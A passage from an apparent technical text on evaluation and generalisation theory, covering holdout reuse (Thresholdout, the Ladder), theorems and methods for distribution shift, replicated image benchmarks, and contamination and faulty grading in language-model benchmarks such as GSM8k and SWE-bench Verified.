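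Honest analysts can overfit in this way too. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random features and a label chosen by coin toss. The analyst kept features whose correlation with the label was large enough, and had the same sign, in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set, but its true accuracy was 50%. The analyst's mistake, which cross-validation would not have prevented, was to use the held-out set both to select features and to test the classifier.

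### Limiting what test scores reveal

The simplest protection is to keep some test data unused until the end. Kaggle, which runs machine-learning competitions, ranks teams on a public part of the test set during a contest and on a private part afterwards. Dwork and colleagues, as well as Blum and Hardt, instead tried to make it safe to reuse the same data by limiting how much each answer reveals about it.

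The *reusable holdout* of Dwork and colleagues uses an algorithm called Thresholdout. When an analyst asks for a model's average loss, Thresholdout compares the averages on the training and held-out sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the held-out average is close to it. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

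The noise makes the answers differentially private, so they reveal little about any single held-out example. Unlike ordinary uniform stability, this protection weakens only gradually as an analyst asks more questions, even if each question depends on earlier answers. Thresholdout can therefore answer exponentially many questions in n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits the training set grows more slowly than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) identifies this limit on overfitting as the method's main restriction and proposes an alternative for confirming findings before publication.

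The guarantee is much weaker at realistic sizes. For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, the constants in the theorem require about 17 million held-out examples. With that much data, each question could have its own fresh test set of 17,000 examples, with a margin below 2 points. The theorem improves on separate test sets only when there are far more questions. A million questions would require about 28 million examples, or only 28 per question if divided up. In the simulation above, Thresholdout prevented overfitting with only 10,000 held-out examples, but it used settings that the proof doesn't cover, and its reported accuracy could be off by as much as 4 points.

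Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* is a rule for leaderboards. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step η, and otherwise repeats the old score. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most about 1/η announcements. The number of models that an adaptive participant can reach is then far smaller than (n + 1)^k. A small step allows more announcements and hence more overfitting, while a large one makes the leaderboard coarse. The best compromise gives an error of order

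(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

With 10,000 examples and a well-chosen step, the full formula gives a margin of about 16 points for 1,000 submissions and 19 points for a million. However, participants learn nothing about submissions that fail to beat the record. The guarantee also assumes that nobody gains extra feedback through other accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that with M accounts, the sample size sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to M, up to logarithmic factors.

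Blum and Hardt also applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings barely changed. This shows that the Ladder does little harm in an ordinary contest. The original leaderboard showed little overfitting, so the result is not evidence that the contest needed the Ladder.

Ordinary use is likely to be safer than the attack, for two reasons. Researchers who care only whether a model beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Hardt and Recht add that competing models tend to make similar mistakes, so a long series of them explores far fewer possibilities than random labels would. Neither reason guarantees safety, but new versions of popular benchmarks have revealed much less overfitting than the worst case allows.

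The choice of test design determines which question the score answers:

| Design | Question answered | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out set | How does this model do on more data from the same source? | Independent examples; model fixed before testing |
| Random sample from an archive | How does this model do on the whole archive? | Random sampling; model fixed before sampling |
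| K-fold cross-validation | How well does this training procedure do on average? | Independent examples; corrected error bars |
| Split by group | How does this model do on new groups? | Independent groups from the same source |
| Split by time | How does this model do in the next period? | Later periods resemble the tested one; dependence fades with time |
| One test set, k models fixed in advance | How does each of the k models do? | Independent examples; no changes in response to scores |
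| Thresholdout | How do models chosen from earlier answers do? | Independent examples; limited overfitting; access only through the algorithm |
| Ladder | How good is the best submission so far? | Independent examples; no feedback outside the leaderboard |

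## Theorems about a change of distribution

The theorems and tests so far assume that future examples come from the same distribution as the data. When the two distributions differ, a guarantee needs a further assumption that links them. The labelled data come from the *source* distribution, and the examples the model is used on come from the *target* distribution. A model's population risks under these distributions are called its source risk and target risk.

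### Three kinds of shift

*Covariate shift* changes how often each input occurs, but not the correct answer to it. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who copies the spam filter from a work mailbox to a home computer. Private messages are much more common there, and the filter may mistake them for spam because it learned only from professional mail.

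*Label shift* changes how common each answer is, but not what the inputs with that answer look like. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) gives the example of a new maintenance policy that makes machine faults rarer. The remaining faults produce the same sensor readings as before.

*Concept shift* changes the correct answer for the same input. In another of Kouw and Loog's examples, a system predicts whether patients will have complications. When the definition of a complication later becomes broader, some of the same patients get different labels.

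Unlabelled target data can reveal a covariate shift, and often the size of a label shift too. Suppose a filter flags 90% of spam and 2% of wanted mail in tests, and 37.2% of all mail in use. If s is the share of spam in use, then 0.90s + 0.02(1 − s) = 0.372, so s is 40%. Pure concept shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, so Kouw and Loog conclude that adapting to it is impossible without labelled target data.

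### A limit on how much likelier anything becomes

Let p(z) and q(z) be the probabilities of a labelled example z under the source and the target. Suppose that no example is more than C times as likely under the target as under the source. Then, for any loss that is never negative,

target risk = Σ q(z)·loss(z) ≤ Σ C·p(z)·loss(z) = C × source risk.

This is the *change-of-measure bound*. Suppose strangers sent 1% of the test mail but send half of the mail in use, and mail within each group is the same as before. A stranger's email is now 50 times as likely and a contact's about half as likely, so C = 50. A filter with a source risk of 0.5% could then have a target risk as high as 25%, which happens if all its errors are on strangers' mail and it gets half of that mail wrong. By the rule of three, 10,000 trials without a failure limit the source failure rate to 0.03%, so the limit on the failure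 rate in use is 1.5%.

The bound needs no hypothesis class and covers all three kinds of shift. However, C is infinite if anything that can happen in use had probability zero under the source. This happens whenever an email's correct label changes outright. C can also become very large when training pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in its data.

### Weighting the examples

If we know the *density ratio* w(z) = q(z)/p(z) for each example, and not only its maximum, we can estimate the target risk from source data:

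target risk = Σ q(z)·loss(z) = Σ p(z)·w(z)·loss(z).

The last sum is the expected value of w × loss under the source. *Importance weighting* therefore multiplies each loss in the source sample by its ratio w and averages the results. Under covariate shift the probabilities of the correct answers cancel, so w depends only on the input, while under label shift it depends only on the answer.

Uneven weights make this estimate less precise. If the losses are independent and have the same variance σ² whatever their weights, the weighted average Σwᵢlossᵢ / Σwᵢ has variance σ²·Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)². An ordinary average of m losses has variance σ²/m, so the *effective sample size* is

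(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

In the example, 100 emails from strangers each have weight 50, and 9,900 emails from contacts each have weight 0.505. The effective sample size is 10,000² / 252,525 ≈ 396. The 10,000 source emails are therefore about as informative as 396 emails from the target, and the margin of error is five times as wide as it would be with 10,000 target emails.

The loss of precision can be unlimited. Kouw and Loog consider a source whose inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a target with the same mean but a larger variance. If the target variance is above 2, the variance of the weights is infinite. One example is then likely to receive a very large weight while the rest count for almost nothing. In practice analysts also have to estimate the weights, typically by choosing weights that make the weighted source inputs resemble the target inputs. Errors in the weights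 carry over to the estimated risk.

Weighting the training data can also change which model the training selects. Redko and colleagues give an example that can be restated for spam filters. Source emails have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Emails scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 are wanted and all others are spam, but the only filters available mark everything below some cutoff as spam. The best cutoff on the source is 0.7, with 10% errors. If all target emails score above 0.9, that filter gets them all wrong. The right weights are zero for emails below 0.9, so training with them chooses a cutoff of 1, which makes no errors on the target.

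### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Importance weighting is useless when the two distributions barely overlap, yet a filter may still work well if the differences between them don't matter to any model in its class. In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound based on this idea. It measures the distance between source S and target T using only the models in the hypothesis class:

div(S, T) = 2 · max over h, h′ of | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |,

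where P_S(h ≠ h′) is the probability that the models h and h′ disagree on an email from S. Let h* be the model with the lowest sum of source and target risk, and let λ be that sum. Writing R_S and R_T for the two risks, the bound is

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½·div(S, T) + λ for every h in the class.

The proof has three steps:

1. As with a network and its compressed surrogate, R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*).
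2. By the definition of the divergence, P_T(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½·div(S, T).
3. If h and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong. So P_S(h ≠ h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

Substituting each step into the one before gives the bound, because R_S(h*) + R_T(h*) = λ.

Analysts can estimate R_S(h) from labelled source data and the divergence from unlabelled data from both domains. To estimate the divergence, they can look for the rule that best separates source emails from target emails, where each candidate rule marks the emails on which some pair of models disagrees. Half the divergence equals 1 minus the sum of the best rule's two error rates. If that rule misclassifies 10% of source emails and 20% of target emails, half the divergence is 0.7, and the bound is of little use. For half-planes, at 95% confidence, the published formula adds 32 percentage points for sampling error with 10,000 unlabelled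 emails from each domain, and 4 points with a million from each.

λ depends on the target labels, so in general it can't be estimated without them. An example that Redko and colleagues take from Ben-David's work shows how much this matters. Suppose a program gives every email a whole-number score from 1 to 2,000, and each filter marks everything above a cutoff as spam. Source emails have odd scores and are all wanted. Target emails have even scores and are all spam. Two filters disagree on the emails between their cutoffs, and any such range contains almost equal shares of odd and even scores, so half the divergence is only 0.001. A filter that lets everything through has a source risk of 0 and a target risk of 1. The bound still holds because λ is 0.999, but nothing in the source labels or the unlabelled target emails reveals this.

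Many methods for neural networks try to lower the first two terms of the bound by training a network to classify the source correctly from internal features whose distribution is the same in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows that this can raise λ. In the paper's example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 above −½. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 below 1½. The rule "class 1 between −½ and 1½" classifies both domains correctly. Moving the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 spreads both evenly between 0 and 1. The divergence is then zero, but the two domains have opposite labels at every point. Any rule's source and target errors now add up to 1, so lowering the source error raises the target error. The paper also proves a more general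 trade-off of this kind for domains whose class frequencies differ.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes a different weakness. λ already includes the source error of h*, so a bound that also adds R_S(h) counts source errors twice. If the best filter errs on 10% of mail and nothing shifts, the bound for that filter is 10% + 20% = 30%. Stavropoulos instead trains h to keep the following quantity small:

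max over f in the class of [ P_T(h ≠ f) − R_S(f) ].

This requires no target labels. Applying it to f = h* shows that P_T(h ≠ h*) is at most this quantity plus R_S(h*). Step 1 of the proof then bounds the target risk by the same quantity plus λ. In the example, the part of the bound other than λ falls from 30% to about 20%, but λ remains unknown.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the target gives probability r to a region that the source never reaches. Two worlds could then have the same source data and the same unlabelled target data, but opposite correct answers throughout that region. A method that relies only on these data behaves identically in both worlds. Each of its answers in the region is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its target risks in the two worlds add up to at least r, and at least one of them is r/2 or more. More source data cannot help, because they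 would also be the same in both worlds.

The assistant that blocks strangers is in this position. If its training data contain no job replies, the data are the same whether the user wants to read those replies or wants no mail from strangers at all.

Redko and colleagues report two theorems by Ben-David and colleagues that extend this argument. Both assume covariate shift, so the correct answer to every input stays the same. One theorem also assumes that λ is small, and the other that the divergence is small. Neither added assumption is enough for a guarantee, because for every learning method there is still a problem on which its target error is at least 50% with probability at least ½.

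Even good overlap between source and target may not help much in practice. Suppose half of all possible emails have one label and the other half have the opposite label. The source covers all emails equally, while the target covers only one of these halves. No email is more than twice as likely under the target as under the source, and one labelled target email would reveal the label of every target email. But a labelled source email does not show whether it belongs to the target, and an unlabelled target email does not show its label. Without further structure, only an email that appears in both samples reveals the target's label. A 2012 theorem of Ben-David and Urner implies that, with 10¹² possible emails, no method can guarantee an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence from fewer than about 837,000 emails in total.

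### What further assumptions buy

*Distributionally robust optimisation* trains a model to minimise its highest risk over a stated set of distributions. If the set contains every distribution that makes no example more than C times as likely as it is under the source distribution, the risk is highest when the examples with the highest losses get as much weight as this limit allows. The highest risk is therefore the average loss on the worst 1/C of source examples. For the 0-or-1 loss, this is C times the source risk, up to a maximum of 1, so minimising it gives no advantage over minimising the source risk.

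A narrower set can be more useful. If only the mix of strangers and contacts can change, the worst case is a mailbox that contains only the group on which the filter does worse. Suppose filter A makes no errors on contacts' mail and errs on 50% of strangers' mail, while filter B errs on 2% of mail from each group. With 1% of mail from strangers, ordinary training selects A, whose source risk is 0.5% against B's 2%. Robust training selects B, whose target risk stays at 2% when strangers send half of the mail. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that this approach needs strong regularisation in large networks, because a network that fits every training example has no loss in any group, which leaves robust training nothing to improve.

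The guarantee covers only the distributions in the set, and someone has to choose them. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a survey of deep learning theory, that natural shifts may not match the threat model a robustness guarantee assumes.

*Invariant risk minimisation*, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses data from several environments, such as different users' mailboxes, to look for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. The hope is that these features are the causes of the label, and that accidental correlations are excluded because they vary between environments. If 90% of strangers' mail is spam in one mailbox and 40% in another, the method should learn not to rely on whether the sender is a stranger. But if wanted mail came only from contacts in every training mailbox, the rule "block strangers" would also pass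 the test of invariance.

Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski raised two further objections in 2020. The first concerns a linear model in which some features are stable and others are accidental. For a combination of accidental features to look stable, its weights must satisfy one equation per environment. If there are at least as many accidental features as environments, such weights generally exist, and a model that uses them has a lower training risk than the intended one. To rule out such models, the number of environments must exceed the number of accidental features. The second objection is that a nonlinear model can meet the criterion almost perfectly in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on targets that differ enough from the training environments, even though the method was designed for such targets.

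*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. With 999 labelled calibration emails, it scores how badly each correct label fits the model's output. For a new email, it includes every label whose score is no higher than the 950th smallest of the 999. If the new email is exchangeable with the others, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 95%. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues extended this to covariate shift in 2019 by weighting each score by its density ratio. The 95% guarantee then holds for the target if the ratios are correct, but the method gives no information about an email that was too rare in the source. For example, if the calibration weights average 1 and the new email's weight is above about 53, that email makes up more than 5% of the total weight and the set includes every label.

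### Models that abstain or raise an alarm

In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a model of learning in which the learner can abstain on individual inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises its requirements. The learner receives labelled source emails and unlabelled target emails, and the model assumes that some rule in the learner's class labels both sets correctly. The learner returns a classifier and a *selector*, which decides when to abstain. The selector may reject at most a fraction ε of source emails. The probability that the selector accepts a target email and the classifier mislabels it must also be at most ε.

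This avoids the two-worlds argument because the learner doesn't have to choose between the worlds. If two rules both fit the source labels but disagree on many target emails, at least one of them is wrong on each of those emails, and the learner can abstain on them. Abstaining loses little on the source because the two rules rarely disagree there. An assistant built this way would abstain on the job replies. However, nothing limits how much of the target it may reject, and searching for disagreeing rules can be computationally intractable even for simple classes of rules.

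In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) let the learner reject the target as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have a target error of at most ε. It must also accept with high probability when the source and target inputs have the same distribution, which rules out a learner that rejects everything. The framework makes no assumption about the target inputs.

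One of their methods first uses the labelled data to locate the boundary between the classes precisely. For half-planes, this leaves a thin wedge where the remaining possible boundaries classify points differently. The learner accepts if few target emails fall inside the wedge. Another method compares the averages of products of up to k features in the two domains and rejects if they differ noticeably. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so if these averages match up to a high enough degree, two polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target.

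These methods are efficient for several classes, including half-spaces (half-planes in any number of dimensions), when the source inputs follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as the normal. For some other classes, testing for shift is much harder than learning. For example, learning convex regions ordinarily takes time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of features, but any testable learner needs time exponential in the number of features. If no rule labels both domains perfectly, an error of order λ is unavoidable even when the learner accepts.

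The 2026 paper by Klivans and colleagues proves that, without assumptions about the source inputs, rejecting whole targets is as hard as abstaining on single emails. A learner that rejects a target has in effect distinguished it from the source. The proof turns this distinction into a weak test for a single email, then combines many such tests to divide the inputs into regions. The resulting learner classifies emails in regions where the original learner accepts and abstains in regions that contain almost only target emails. Known hardness results also carry over through this equivalence, so an efficient testable learner for half-spaces with arbitrary source inputs would solve a long-standing open problem. Klivans and colleagues avoid this obstacle by letting the learner, before it receives the target data, ask for the correct labels of inputs it chooses.

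Under the original definition, a learner must accept if the input distributions are identical but may reject otherwise, even when the change is harmless. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a learner for a *tolerant* version of the definition, which also requires acceptance when the target is close to the source. A learner may also accept and return the rule that blocks all strangers if wanted mail from strangers makes up less than ε of the target.

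## Benchmarks repeated on new data

Researchers often compare models on test sets that the field has used for years. In the worst case, this reuse could make the scores almost meaningless. Even a small change in the data could also make the scores a poor guide to performance on new examples. To find out what happens in practice, several groups have collected new test data and run existing models on it.

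### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains only some of the suitable images from the larger collection it was drawn from. For *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) selected about 2,000 more images from that collection under the original instructions. They also matched the mix of subjects within each class. In the airplane class, for example, the most common keyword was "stealth bomber". All 30 models they tested were less accurate on the new images, most by 4 to 10 percentage points.

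A larger study by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, covered at least 31 models on CIFAR-10 and 65 on ImageNet, for which they collected 10,000 new images from the photo site Flickr. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed:

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
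|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the relationship between original and new accuracy well. On CIFAR-10, new accuracy is roughly 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points, so a model that scored one point higher on the original test tended to score about 1.69 points higher on the new one. On ImageNet, the slope is 1.11.

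### Overfitting or harder images?

With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one point, so chance cannot explain an 11-point drop. One possible explanation is adaptive overfitting. Researchers had picked models and settings by their scores on the original test images, which could have inflated those scores. The other is that the new images were slightly harder, despite efforts to match them to the originals.

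Adaptive overfitting should affect later models most, because they followed more rounds of tuning. Their accuracy on new images would then level off while their original scores kept rising. Slopes above 1 instead mean that accuracy on new images rose faster than the original scores.

Recht and colleagues also found that small choices in collecting images had large effects on accuracy. For ImageNet, they showed each candidate image to at least ten online workers and recorded its *selection frequency*, the share who agreed that it belonged to its class. Their main test set matched the selection frequencies of the original, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. When they instead required a frequency of at least 70%, the drop was 3.2 points. With the ten most frequently selected images in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher. All three sets came from the same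 pool, and the researchers had removed incorrect labels from each.

The matching was biased. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that a frequency measured with ten workers is noisy. Many Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, so a high measured frequency among them is often due to chance. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out most poor images, so an ImageNet image with the same measured frequency is probably a better example than the Flickr one. Matching on measured frequency therefore produces a harder test set. In a simplified model with ten workers per image and one illustrative choice of constants, about 29% of the matched set effectively comes from the unfiltered pool.

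Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new images had averaged slightly higher in the earlier measurements. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Adaptive overfitting, another unintended shift or both could account for those points.

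### Public and private leaderboards

The slopes also can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Testing for that requires a second test set from exactly the same distribution. Kaggle competitions provide one, because they usually split their test data randomly into public and private parts.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. The two scores were nearly equal in 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In the other, the organisers had not split the data at random. Two more competitions showed large differences among the top 10% of submissions. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and the other had about 4,000 recordings from seven people, so its effective sample size was very small. In the remaining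 competitions, any overfitting was typically below one percentage point.

The most popular of the accuracy competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test examples. For those numbers, the worst-case bound on reuse with adaptive choices allows an error of about 94 percentage points, while the finite-class bound for models fixed in advance allows 0.5. A competition to predict insurance purchases had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public examples. Its top submissions scored about one point too high, close to the 1.1 points allowed by the bound for models fixed in advance. Competitors' choices did depend on earlier scores, but the error was about as large as one would expect if they had not.

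This doesn't contradict the theory, since a worst-case bound only limits the harm. The earlier explanations, that researchers in effect follow the Ladder's rule and that their models resemble one another, would both explain it. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring either.

Roelofs and colleagues found signs of mild overfitting with a more sensitive check, which calculated how often a random split would produce differences as large as those observed. Many competitions had more large differences than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of examples, even a negligible difference is statistically detectable. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the platform, also found that public and private scores generally rise and fall together, though with considerable variance.

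### Language models and leaked questions

Reusing a test set reveals only scores, but language models can be exposed to the questions and answers themselves, because developers train them on text from the internet, where many tests are public. This exposure is called *contamination*. A contaminated model depends on the test data, so the usual confidence interval does not apply, even if nobody used the test to choose a model.

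The most direct check is to write new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, hired people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8k, a public test of school arithmetic. Annotators shown one new problem among four old ones identified it 22% of the time, against 20% by chance. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones, so the new ones were not noticeably harder.

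Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every model size. Models that assigned GSM8k's questions a higher probability also tended to lose more, which suggests partial memorisation. The leading models lost little or nothing. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved over half of the new problems, so memorisation explained only part of its score.

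Exams held after a model's release offer another check. *MathArena* (2025) tested more than 50 models on mathematics competitions. On AIME, an American school competition, many models scored higher on the 2024 problems than expected from their 2025 results, often by 10–20%. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a gap of this size could be due to chance for any one model. Eight of the 2025 problems already existed online in a similar form, so even new exams may overlap with training data.

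Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) did this for several public benchmarks and found that accuracy fell across 34 models but their ranking changed little. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Most did worse as the wording moved further from the original, with average losses of 20 points in law and ethics. However, rewording can also make a question harder, so a lower score does not prove memorisation.

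Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by adding a control. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. They reworded the reports, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. The success rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes did not lower success rates on the control tasks, which were created after the models' release, although the models needed more steps. This suggests that much of the loss on the older tasks came from removing familiar cues.

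Some models can reproduce test questions and answers from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four *base models*, which have not yet been trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other test questions with their answers. Over the whole experiment, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including the reference solutions and in one case a typo. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

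When the researchers marked every reproduced example as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, taking it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This correction is too harsh as an estimate of ability, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised, and it cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to under 4%. The correction can also miss questions that a model learned from but didn't recite word for word. ERNIE's fall in rank still shows why contamination is more dangerous for rankings than ordinary reuse of a test set. Leaked questions can help one developer's model far more than another's, while years of tuning on ImageNet seem to have affected the models tested on it about equally.

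### When the grader is wrong

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had first published in August 2024. The audit behind this decision, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

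- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution didn't need.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description never mentioned.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a model had often failed, so it can't be used as an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that failed all 82 would score at most 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

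OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact task text for some tasks. This shows that the models had been exposed to the tasks, but not how much the exposure raised their scores.

Contamination and faulty grading make each other worse. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. A model with equal programming skill but no memory of the parameter would probably have failed. Scores near the top of the scale could therefore depend more on prior exposure than on skill.

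Other reviews agree that the benchmark has problems. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels it "Flawed". *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the problem report or its comments already contained the solution for about a third of successful fixes on SWE-bench.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after a second audit, which it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while engineers judged 34.1% broken. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so even on the lower estimate they must have passed some broken tasks, perhaps including some whose tests were too lenient.

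A larger sample of tasks from the same source would not have fixed any of these problems. The theorems concern the average loss the grader assigns, and a faulty grader assigns the wrong loss to new tasks as well as old ones.

### Larger shifts

The rebuilt image tests were meant to involve no shift. In 2021, Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published *WILDS*, a set of ten datasets designed to measure larger shifts that occur in real use. In one, a model learns to recognise tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of about 93% on new images from those hospitals, but only 70% on images from a different hospital. In another, a model that detects toxic online comments was right 92% of the time overall, but only 56% on the combination of label and mentioned demographic group where it did worst.

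Several methods designed for such shifts, including invariant risk minimisation, rarely did better than ordinary training. Robust training over groups was an exception on the comment data, where it raised the worst group's accuracy to about 70%. It had an advantage because it was given the relevant groups during training.

In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz introduced *DomainBed*, a collection of seven image datasets that each contain several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained models on all domains but one and tested them on the one left out. When every method used the same kind of network and had the same opportunity for tuning, none beat plain empirical risk minimisation by more than about one percentage point in average accuracy. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, because a developer facing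 a new domain has no labels from it to tune on.

The theory behind the special methods could still be correct despite these results. Its assumptions may not hold for real data, or a handful of training domains may be too few to separate stable features from accidental ones, as in the objection about counting environments.

### Accuracy on the line

In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared models' accuracy before and after many larger shifts in photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures. As in the rebuilt image tests, accuracy before the shift in most cases predicted accuracy after it almost perfectly, even across very different kinds of model.

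The relation is closest to a straight line if each accuracy is first converted to a *z-score*, the point on the standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Recht and colleagues had suggested a simple model that would produce such a line. Every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. If difficulties are normally distributed on both tests, then

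z after the shift = u · (z before the shift) + v,

where u depends on how much difficulties vary on each test and v also depends on how much harder the images become on average.

If u = 1 and v = −0.5, accuracies of 50%, 84.1% and 97.7% fall to 30.9%, 69.1% and 93.3%. The best classifier's accuracy falls the least, even though the images became harder by the same amount for all three. So the steep slope on CIFAR-10 is not by itself evidence that newer models are more robust to a shift.

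None of the theorems about distribution shift guarantees a line like this. Even if no example becomes more than twice as likely under the shift, two models that each err on 10% of source examples could have target error rates of 0% and 20%. The line depends on the models making similar mistakes, as they do with current training methods and datasets.

In 2022 Christina Baek and colleagues found that where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree with each other tends to follow nearly the same line. Agreement can be measured on unlabelled data, so it can be used to estimate accuracy after a shift without target labels. This works in many cases, but the two-worlds argument rules out a guarantee.

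For the tumour images and some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found only a weak relation between models' accuracy on the original test and their accuracy on the new data. Training data can also affect how well accuracy carries over. OpenAI's CLIP, a 2021 model, learned from 400 million captioned images instead of ImageNet's training set. It matched a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, with both scoring 76.2% on the ImageNet test. On the rebuilt test, CLIP scored 70.1% and the ResNet 64.3%. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the ResNet 25.2%.

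Even models trained on the same data can generalise differently. In 2019 Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random choices made during training, and their accuracy on the standard test ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs in which the second sentence swapped subject and object, such as "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge". A model that relies on shared words will wrongly say that the second follows from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, so copies with almost the same standard test scores had learned quite different rules.

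## Guarantees for scores other than accuracy

The basic theorems hold for any bounded loss that someone can compute on an example, so a loss of 1 can stand for a wrong label, a leaked password or a rude reply.

Suppose an email assistant drafts replies, and its designers have a rule that no reply may disclose what another person wrote in confidence. Let the loss be 1 if a reply breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. For an assistant fixed in advance and n independent test emails, with probability at least 1 − δ,

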